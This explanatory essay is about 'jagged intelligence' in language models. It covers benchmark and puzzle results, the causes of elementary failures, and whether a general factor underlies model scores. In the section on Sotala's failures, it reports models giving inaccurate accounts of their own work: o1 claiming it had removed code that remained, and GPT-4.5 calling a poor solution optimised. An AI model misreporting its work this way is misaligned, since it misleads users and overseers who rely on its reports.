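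Language models broke that expectation because their training doesn't take them through skills in a child's order. They get good at whatever helps to predict text and whatever developers reward. Textbooks explain eigenvectors at length, but few texts explain that if you leave your jacket at home, you also leave the things in its pockets. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called the result "jagged intelligence", as The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* recounts. A system with jagged intelligence is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find easier. Karpathy wrote that in humans, by contrast, many kinds of knowledge and problem solving improve together from birth to adulthood.

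### Mathematics at the research level

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Tier 4, its hardest part, contains research-level problems. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 97.6% on the second version of Tier 4. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, scored 83.0%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%.

The answers to those problems were already known. Open problems are better evidence of research ability, because no answer could have leaked into the training data. Astra's announcement included two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. The first concerns small gaps. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped to lower it to 186. The second concerns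 unusually large gaps. Astra improved a term in a bound that had stayed the same for more than 80 years.

Both results improve known bounds, and the size of a reduction is a poor measure of its difficulty. Still, a specialist had just lowered the first bound by 6, and the work with Astra lowered it by another 54. OpenAI also says that Astra had already helped solve other long-standing open problems in mathematics.

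### Sotala's failures

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (April 2025) collects simple tasks that the models of the day got wrong. One was a sliding puzzle in which the model had to move six pieces on a three-by-three grid into a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote that it had double-checked its solution several times, but one piece vanished from the board partway through and later reappeared. The other four models Sotala tried all moved a piece diagonally, which the rules forbid, and one of them, GPT-4.5, described its 30-move answer as optimised.

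The shortest solution has 15 moves. A reader of the post pointed out that nothing shorter can work, because the pieces have to travel 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares to reach their places, which adds up to 15. Oddly, when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable search method and then wrote a program that found the 15-move answer to his puzzle.

Another failure came from a user who played tic-tac-toe against OpenAI's o1. The user won game after game in the same conversation with the same fork, a position that threatens two winning lines at once. When o1 finally avoided it, the user set up a different fork, and o1 conceded although it was one move from winning. The rest of the list included these cases:

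- Claude and GPT models up to GPT-4o, told to coach someone and ask exactly one question at a time, kept asking several.
- o1 twice returned code that still contained an outdated function, while claiming to have removed it.
- Claude gave a character aged two or three the inner life of a child of four to seven.
- In a story set among people who were centuries old, Claude credited a teenager with decades or centuries of experience.
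- A character left her jacket in a closet with an item in the pocket, and later in the scene Claude had her touch the item in her pocket.

Sotala thought that models apply the nearest familiar pattern without checking whether it fits. In one story, two federal agents had to investigate a haunted hospital, and Claude suggested that they pose as health inspectors. People in undercover stories do this, but these agents had the legal authority to walk in. Claude saw the problem as soon as Sotala mentioned it. Sotala was sure that developers could easily train models to avoid each of these mistakes, and said in advance that a model which passed all his tests would not change his mind. He was worried because so much training on similar tasks had not already prevented them.

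### What still goes wrong in late 2026

Models solved the sliding puzzle first. Readers soon reported that o1 and o3 had solved it by writing and running a search program, and o4-mini-high also found the right answer, probably in the same way. Writing a program works around the weakness but doesn't remove it. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (November 2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, a similar grid with one empty square. The models lost track of the board and made invalid moves. Even when given a list of the valid moves at every turn, they went in loops or made moves that brought them no closer to the goal.

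Another of Sotala's readers reported that GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe in the familiar way, though the version that reasons before answering blocked the fork and won. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested newer models in 100 games each against a perfect opponent. They counted only positions where some moves are worse than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes, GPT-5.4 chose a best move 98.1% of the time, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did so 95.7% of the time. Most of the smaller models made four to twelve mistakes per 100 moves.

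The same three leading models each played ten games of Connect Four against a search program and won none, lasting about ten moves on average. Rada and Lisý call this a game that a casual player can master, but the search program simulated 5,000 continuations before each move. Many casual players would also lose to it, so the result is weaker evidence of an elementary failure than it looks.

The closest later parallel to o1's string of identical defeats comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tested models on a card game called Earthborne Rangers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the rulebook and could take notes, but they did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. The game is hardly elementary, since people may need dozens of playthroughs to master it. GPT-6 Astra, which learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 quickly,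 was released after the models tested.

The coaching and fiction failures are harder to settle, because no program can check the answers and readers mostly retested the puzzles. Sotala added a later example in which Claude Opus 4 checked a coach's messages against a ten-sentence limit and reported that they broke it because they were under ten sentences. OpenAI describes Astra as much better than its predecessors at remembering earlier constraints when a user changes direction, but gives no figure.

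For the newest models, the best evidence is a test that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions in text and images. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in groups of four that vary the wording or layout but keep the logic, and a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four correctly on four attempts each. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports the results:

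| Model | Groups with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of 18 models | 18.6% |

Gemini 4 Carbon is an especially clear case of a jagged profile. The outlet that published Faisal's article credits the model with settling the three-dimensional case of a 69-year-old conjecture in geometry, yet the model erred at least once on about a fifth of these groups. But GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, while human raters averaged 90.8%. The best model's elementary failures are therefore fairly rare now, even though the designers chose questions that are hard for machines and easy for people.

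### Where the gaps come from

Some failures begin when software splits text into tokens, before the model processes it. The word "strawberry" may reach a model as three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by an identification number. The number for "berry" doesn't show that it contains two r's. To count the r's, which a person can do by looking, the model must have learned the spelling from other text. Machines Do It Better (2026) built a small set of easy questions, including counting questions, from examples that language models had struggled with. A related problem affects board games, because a tic-tac-toe grid typed as text reaches the model as one long line, which puts squares that are adjacent in a column several tokens apart.

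Gaps in the training data are another cause. Sotala thought that Claude made toddlers too clever because few stories portray a toddler's inner life accurately. In a better-known case, a question that spread online in February 2026 asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. In a test described in R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, 42 of 53 models said to walk. Text about short trips mostly recommends walking, and hardly anyone writes that a car wash requires a car. Yubo Li and colleagues tested six open-source models and found that the distance affected the answer between 8.7 and 38 times as strongly as the goal of washing the car. IBM attributed the wrong answers partly to the question's ambiguity.

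In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) makes the role of data easier to see by training a model only on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model's language has 17 symbols: the 15 tiles, the blank and a full stop. Each "sentence" gives a starting board and then the moves that solve it. The puzzle has about ten trillion solvable starting boards, so even a million sentences would cover only one in ten million, and the model has to generalise from those. If every sentence records a good solution, the training data also contains no examples of recovering from a bad move, so it doesn't prepare the model for the first one it makes.

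Reinforcement learning after pretraining makes models' abilities more uneven. Karpathy, quoted in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, argues that models improve most where a program can check the answer, such as code that comes with tests. No program can check whether a fictional two-year-old sounds like a real one, and people judge that slowly and disagree. This explains much of the gap between models' performance on FrontierMath, where every answer can be checked, and in coaching, where a developer would first have to define a good conversation.

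Most of the elementary failures in DeepMind's test now come from misperceiving the picture. These errors, often a misjudged position or direction or a miscount of objects, caused about 73% of the wrong answers. The previous generation of models had much worse vision. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a set of 388 tasks based on skills that children develop very early. The best model scored 49.7% and adults 94.1%. On a shorter version, most of the leading models scored below the average three-year-old. In one task, a model chose the wrong piece to fill a gap in a honeycomb because it put the geometry into words and lost the exact outline. A child can compare the shapes without describing them. Models have similar trouble reading analogue clocks, where the AI Index reports a score of 50.1% for the best model and 90.1% for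 people.

### Small errors over many steps

A model can also be good at every part of a task and still fail the whole. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row and has a 99% chance of success at each. Its chance of getting through all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step of a 100-step task, independently of the other steps. It has a 90% chance of getting through the first ten steps, but only a 37% chance of finishing. If its reliability rises to 99.9% per step, its chance of finishing rises to about 90%. An improvement that would barely show in a test of single questions can therefore make an agent succeed at long tasks it used to fail most of the time.

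This helps explain why models have done much better at answering research questions than at carrying out research. The AI Index reports that in 2025 models scored 93% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2% for human experts. But the best systems scored below 20% at replicating whole astrophysics papers. Task length also partly explains why leading models complete fewer than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

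The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, and neither assumption is quite true. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in DeepMind's test were independent, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did so for 92.4% of the groups. It must therefore repeatedly get the same small number of questions wrong, and a task that avoids such questions is much less likely to fail than the calculation predicts. An agent that can test its code can also notice and repair a mistake. On the other hand, one mistake can make the next more likely, as when o1 wrongly said that it had removed a function and then continued to work as if it had.

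### Better models or patched gaps

A developer who reads that models fail at tic-tac-toe can add it to the training. Sotala's tests have been public since April 2025, so success on them could reflect broad improvement or fixes for those specific failures.

Several results look like patching. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, from October 2026, reports that the strongest of the small models trained on a board game played legal moves up to 100% of the time but found the best move in only 71% to 74% of positions. Training fixed the most obvious mistake and left a less visible one. GPT-6 Astra is a larger example. Its mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply, but its overall score from the independent tester Artificial Analysis stayed at about 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It got worse at customer support, scientific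 programming in Python and reasoning about long documents. One of Sotala's readers also found that o4-mini-high, a reasoning model, blundered into checkmate within six moves of a chess game. The older GPT-4o had played 24 fairly good moves before it began hallucinating pieces, though one game per model is weak evidence.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) tested 44 models against an opponent that moves at random, which any beginner should beat. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and other models won 0.7%. The best reasoning models won nearly every game. Reasoning models also had far fewer games end early because they failed to follow instructions, a difference that is hard to attribute to chess practice.

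Rada and Lisý provide the strongest evidence for broad improvement, by testing models on disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to every number, and another turns the game into a story about crossing a river in three jumps. A model that had only memorised tic-tac-toe positions should do much worse at these, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in any of them, and GPT-5.4 chose a best move at least 97% of the time.

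Models often recognised the disguised game, so they could still have drawn on memory. But on the version with 5 added, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, chose a best move 99.1% of the time, though it named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries. Its score fell from 95.6% on the ordinary game to 70.3% on the river story, which shows that wording can make a smaller model play worse.

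The effect of reasoning effort supports the same conclusion. On ordinary tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 mini chose a best move 75.8% of the time at low effort and 92.2% at high effort. Both runs used the same weights, so extra training can't explain the improvement. More time to check threats and replies helps with many games and many other tasks. Sotala came to agree with some of this. He had been about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but lowered this to at most 30% after discussing it with readers.

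Both things are therefore happening, and reasoning probably accounts for the larger part of the improvement on puzzles and games. Its share is less clear on tasks that nobody can check. A better test would use fifty unpublished variants of a simple question that models have failed, such as the car-wash question, with tyre shops, dog groomers and piano tuners in place of the car wash. If the next models improved as much on the variants as on the famous original, the improvement would be broad. DeepMind's test comes close to this design, since 432 of its 544 questions are private. Google says leading models made significant progress on it in the six months before its release, which suggests broad improvement.

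### Two systems with the same average

A jagged profile causes trouble for any word that applies to a system or doesn't. Suppose two invented systems have these success rates:

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 95% | 35% |
| Programming | 95% | 35% |
| Reading pictures | 35% | 95% |
| Keeping to simple instructions | 35% | 95% |
| Average | 65% | 65% |

A and B are both general if "general" means an average of at least 60%, and neither is if it means at least 50% on every task. They get the same result under both rules, as they would under any rule that treats the four tasks alike. But A is the better choice for checking a proof, and B is the better choice for inspecting a warehouse from photographs.

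If a third system, C, scores 65% on every task, all three have the same average, but only C's average predicts its score on an untried task. The scores of A and B differ from that average by 30 points on every task.

The systems differ even more on tasks that combine abilities. Suppose a job requires reading a chart in a photograph and then doing advanced mathematics with the figures, and that success at one part doesn't affect the other. Systems A and B each succeed 33% of the time (0.35 × 0.95). System C succeeds 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), although it is much worse than A at the mathematics. On a job that combines programming and mathematics, A succeeds 90% of the time. How capable a jagged system looks therefore depends heavily on which of its abilities a job combines.

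### Uneven people

People are uneven too, and a brilliant mathematician may be unable to cook or drive. One of Sotala's readers tried the sliding puzzle under conditions like a model's, typing everything out with no separate drawings or copying and pasting. The reader tried to move a piece into an occupied square, forgot that Star had moved and mixed up the current board with the target, but eventually found a 15-move solution. Another reader pointed out that people are poor at transferring what they learn. Students who have just learned a puzzle often fail to recognise it when the names and pictures change. By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro played disguised tic-tac-toe better than many people would.

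The comparison also works for some strategies. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) describes how GPT-5 got through the children's game Pokémon Red by raising one very powerful creature and using it to overwhelm every opponent. The post's author remembers playing the same way at age six.

The comparison with people's uneven abilities works less well within a single subject. People differ enormously in which subjects they know, but someone who has mastered the hard part of a subject can nearly always do the easy part. A chess master may be bad at French but knows how a bishop moves. Language models can fail at the easy part. Claude, for example, named the right search method for a sliding puzzle but made illegal moves when given one.

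People also tend to notice when they have gone wrong. The reader who typed out the sliding puzzle made several mistakes but caught them, redrew the board and changed plan. Claude double-checked its work repeatedly but missed that a piece had disappeared. Reasoning models have become better at noticing their mistakes, and if that continues, the difference may not last.

The most practical difference is that we have had a lifetime to learn other people's weaknesses. Nobody asks a colleague to multiply nine-digit numbers in their head, because everyone knows they would probably get it wrong. In the Indian Express, Anuradha Weeraman, an engineer in Sri Lanka who had asked chatbots a similar question about driving to a repair shop, says it is not easy to tell when these systems will fail at things a human can do. Predicting failures gets easier as people learn that pictures cause most of them,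 but each new model changes where the weaknesses are.

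## Whether one common factor runs through model scores

Real models mostly don't have opposite strengths the way the invented systems A and B did, where A was good at mathematics but not at reading pictures. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). "Generally capable" could therefore describe a measurable property that models have to different degrees, even if "general" fails as a category.

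Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single quantity, which he called g, explains this. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in those scores.

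Researchers still disagree about what g is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes g as a well-established statistical regularity from the claim, which is not well established, that a single mental capacity causes it. Each test might instead draw on many small abilities, some of them shared with other tests. In that case g would resemble a price index, which summarises price changes but doesn't cause them.

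### The one-factor model

The simplest version of the idea is

score = loading × factor + remainder

Researchers first convert each test score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average, which puts all the tests on one scale. The factor is a model's general ability, on the same kind of scale. A test's loading is how strongly its score depends on that ability, and the remainder is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If the remainders on different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

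If three tests all correlate with each other at 0.8, each has a loading of √0.8, or about 0.89, on their common factor. A model with a factor score of 2 should then score about 1.8 on every test. The part of each score that the factor doesn't explain has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, so the model's scores would usually fall between 0.9 and 2.7.

The factor accounts for the square of the loading, which is 80% of the variation in each test. Many studies report something slightly different, the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. For these three tests its share is

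(1 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.87

The component accounts for 87% of the variation because it includes some of the variation specific to each test as well as what the tests share. Even with three unrelated tests, it would account for a third. A component that explains 90% of the variation is therefore not directly comparable to a factor that explains 75%, especially when the number of tests differs.

### What the studies found

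In the earliest study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors rather than one in the scores of models from the GPT-3 era. They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together the three factors explained 82% of the variation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but were worse at predicting ordinary text, a pattern that a single factor cannot represent. However, the sample was small, and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly.

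Larger samples soon pointed to one dominant dimension. In the data Ilić and Gignac collected in March 2024, all 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that three components captured about 97% of the variation in scores, with the first capturing most of it.

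The models in those studies are now old, but Krakauer's 2026 study found much the same. So did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which uses a leaderboard from July.

| Study | Year | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33% (largest of three factors) |
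| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 | 65.6% (factor) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 2024 | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% (component) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% (factor) |
| Krakauer | 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% (component) |
| Zhu | 2026 | 96 | 12 | 79.4% (component) |

(Zhu's 96 are configurations, so one model can appear at several levels of reasoning effort.)

To decide how many dimensions are real, Zhu compared the components with those from random tables of the same size. In units where each test contributes a variation of 1, the first component measured 9.53, above its random threshold of 1.79, and the second measured 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. This rule is cautious, and looser rules give more dimensions. Zhu cites a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that found eight factors.

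A dimension too small to pass the random-table test can still help predict scores. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work, a single average of the other tests explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. But this gain disappeared with methods based on decision trees.

### What the first factor leaves out

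Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation that a single common factor leaves unexplained. On benchmarks created since 2023, the first component captured about half of the total variation, and the second was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that score high on the second component are good at acting as agents on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author's looked at the list of tests and said "it's Claude". The five models scoring highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

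Epoch AI compares two explanations of the dominant component of model scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that do everything. Similarly, large supermarkets stock more kinds of both cheese and batteries than small ones do, but ordering extra cheese doesn't bring in any batteries.

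Test scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on practice environments for particular industries is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, since practice in one industry may also help in others.

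Krakauer argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, with models gaining one skill partly by giving up some of another. After he subtracted the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between what remained were negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation, because the first component is nearly an average of the five tests, and a model that beats its own average on one test has to fall below it on others. With five equally correlated tests, the subtraction gives every pair a correlation of exactly −0.25, even without any trade-offs. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing code (0.53). These correlations suggest smaller groups of related skills, though the data cover only 19 models.

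### Size, compute and release date

The common factor among models could reflect differences in size and training, much as shoe size correlates with spelling among children aged five to sixteen because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models built in the same way, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which accounts for more than 90% of the variation. Across the more varied models of Ilić and Gignac, general ability correlated at 0.54 with the number of weights, and the benefit of extra weights shrank as models grew.

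Leading developers now rarely publish the size of their models, so Zhu used release date instead, and Krakauer also adjusted for it. The method is to estimate the score expected on each test from a model's release date, subtract that from its actual score, and repeat the analysis on the differences. If release date accounts for half the variation in each of the three tests in the example, the correlation between the differences is 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the first component's share drops from 87% to 73%.

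Krakauer's real figures fell by a similar amount, from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's study, the first factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the contribution of release date is uncertain. A large common factor remained in both studies. Zhu also reports that when Ryan Kearns removed the expected effect of scale from an older leaderboard, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

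The part of the common factor that release date or compute explains isn't necessarily spurious. More training does make models more able, and later models also benefit from better data and methods. If compute drives the factor, that helps explain why the factor exists. But it weakens the case for a single inner ability, because the same compute could improve many separate skills at once. The factor is also less useful to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, because in a sample of old and new models, much of what it measures is the difference between the two groups.

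### Models that are nearly copies

Statistical methods for human tests assume that each person is a separate case, but many language models are slight modifications of other models. If a sample consisted of a thousand models, each a copy of either one good model or one bad model, any two tests on which the good model did better would correlate perfectly.

To limit near-copies, Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to 591. They first used a program that groups near-identical results, which left 2,680. They then removed models that had since disappeared from the site, and finally those with the same number of weights and very similar names. Two less strictly filtered samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. When Zhu kept only one entry for each base model, the first factor's share rose to 90.2%. Near-copies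 therefore don't seem to create the factor.

Discarding copies doesn't make the remaining models independent, however. As Krakauer points out, their training texts overlap heavily, each new model is an attempt to improve on the last, and developers know the benchmarks and work towards them. Similarly, if a school teaches algebra and French to every class, the pupils who studied most will be good at both, but this is little evidence about pupils elsewhere. A model trained in a very different way might not fit the pattern, and testing more models like the existing ones can't rule that out.

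### Tests that everyone passes

A test can measure differences in ability only while the scores differ. Suppose one model would correctly answer 98% of all possible questions of some type, and a better one 99%. On a test of 200 such questions, the better model would average two mistakes and the weaker one four. The weaker model would still tie or beat the better one about 27% of the time by chance. If every model in a study is in this range, their ranking on the test depends largely on luck, and the test's correlation with other tests falls even if a common ability still exists.

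Testers call such a test saturated. Zhu cites a review that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks saturated. Adding older models restores the spread in scores but also brings back the effect of release date. The strength of a common factor therefore depends a good deal on which models a researcher includes.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is partly a response to saturation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that

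expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. With α set at 2, an easy test of difficulty 2 and a hard one of difficulty 4 would give these scores:

| Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% |
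| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 88% |

Going from 4 to 5 barely changes the score on the easy test but adds 38 points on the hard one. Scores from models that took both tests establish the difference in difficulty, so the method can compare a model that took only the easy test with one that took only the hard test. The same formula, applied to single questions, is the basis of item response theory, which psychologists use to find out how hard each exam question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

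The index also tracks some results that weren't used to build it. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, while single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate. But the index assumes a single dimension, so its existence is not evidence that there is only one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities don't reduce to a single number and say they chose one for simplicity. They also think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model still fails them.

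### Tasks outside the tests

The common factor would be most useful if it predicted how a model does on tasks that nobody has tried. Ruan and colleagues showed that it can predict some results outside the tests that define it. Using standard benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, although none of those benchmarks tested agents.

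Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. The model sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning, searches boxes for hidden tokens, and completes patterns of shapes (Raven's matrices). The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. But when the matrices were pictures, the correlation with that average was only 0.09. Both figures are rough because there were at most ten models. Still, pictures also caused most of the errors in Google DeepMind's test of elementary questions, and a factor drawn mainly from text would do little to predict those errors.

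The factors found in model scores depend on which tests are included. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, shows this unintentionally. It applied a form of item response theory that allows for several abilities to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what the benchmarks were for, and it found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, which here mostly means refusing harmful requests. Ten of the benchmarks came from a safety collection. Scores on one of them, HarmBench, had a correlation of 0.90 in absolute value with the safety dimension and only 0.32 with reasoning. With just the six reasoning benchmarks, the analysis would have had little chance of finding the second dimension, and a single score would have looked sufficient.

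A test's label doesn't reliably indicate what the test adds. BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and the right collection for AI may be different.

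### Degree and kind

The evidence supports calling one language model more generally capable than another of broadly similar design, meaning that it will probably do better on another test of the usual sort. It is harder to say how much more capable it is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same difference in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but another gain of 1.05 might mean a larger or smaller change in what a model can do.

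The factor also doesn't set a threshold at which a system becomes general. Ilić and Gignac note that general intelligence appears in people at every level of ability. They cite a proposal to define AGI the same way, by the pattern of correlations rather than by human-level performance. The weak models of early 2024 already met that definition. But a correlation describes a group of models, so the factor can't establish whether a single model such as GPT-6 Astra is general. It can only show where that model stands among others.

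This kind of analysis can't detect an ability that all the models lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. When every model scores zero, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. A common factor could therefore explain 99% of the differences between models even if none of them could store long-term memories. A test of seeing ultraviolet light would have the same problem in a study of people.

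A high factor score is not enough to distinguish wide task coverage from runtime learning, because practice on similar questions can also raise it. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training.

Readers can't tell from a low score alone whether a system is narrow or weak. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's warning that narrow models may get low scores on the index "despite being very capable within their domain". On the same benchmarks, Deep Blue would score the same as a language model that could barely form a sentence. A reader would need to know that Deep Blue was built for chess to interpret that score correctly.

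## Whether any system can be general

Some critics argue that people are narrow, as Deep Blue was, though they can do more things, and that "general" has therefore never accurately described any system. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. Both sides accept a theorem from the 1990s about the limits of learning, and much of the dispute is about what follows from it.

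### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose an island has two kinds of mushroom, red and brown, and each kind is either safe or poisonous. A learner finds out about the red kind and has to guess about the brown. There are four possible islands, and three simple rules for guessing do as follows:

| Red (seen) | Brown (hidden) | "Same as red" | "Opposite of red" | "Always safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong | Right |
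| Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Each rule is right on two islands out of four, and no other rule can do better. Once the learner knows whether the red mushroom is safe, two islands remain possible, and they differ on the brown mushroom. Any guess about it is right on one island and wrong on the other. This holds whether the red mushroom is safe or poisonous, so every learner averages 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

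David Wolpert proved general results of this kind in the 1990s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short version. If every function from inputs to labels is equally likely, any learner's average accuracy on unseen inputs is 1 divided by the number of labels. More training data doesn't help, because the labels already seen carry no information about the others. In such a world, even after 1,000 years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one.

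The 50% depends on treating all four islands as equally likely. If the two kinds of mushroom usually match, so that each matching island has a 40% chance and each of the others 10%, "same as red" is right 80% of the time and "opposite of red" only 20%. But unequal chances don't always make one rule better than another. If the red kind is safe on 90% of islands and the brown kind is independently safe on half, every rule is right 50% of the time. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly warns that, for search problems, knowing that real problems are not equally likely isn't enough to determine which method to use.

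*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) describes another form of the theorem, which doesn't use averages and says that every learner fails on some tasks where another learner succeeds. In the table, "same as red" fails on the island where only the brown kind is poisonous, and "opposite of red" gets it right. This is true however likely each island is, but it doesn't show that anyone will land on the one where their rule fails.

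### The argument that people are specialised

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history. Programs that play far better than Carlsen are not particularly hard to write, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. They also point out that some animals find their way by echoes, which people cannot do well.

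These examples show that the limits of human skill are low, but they are weaker evidence that people can learn only a few kinds of thing. Almost anyone can learn to play a legal game of chess and beat a beginner. Some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, though far less precisely than a bat.

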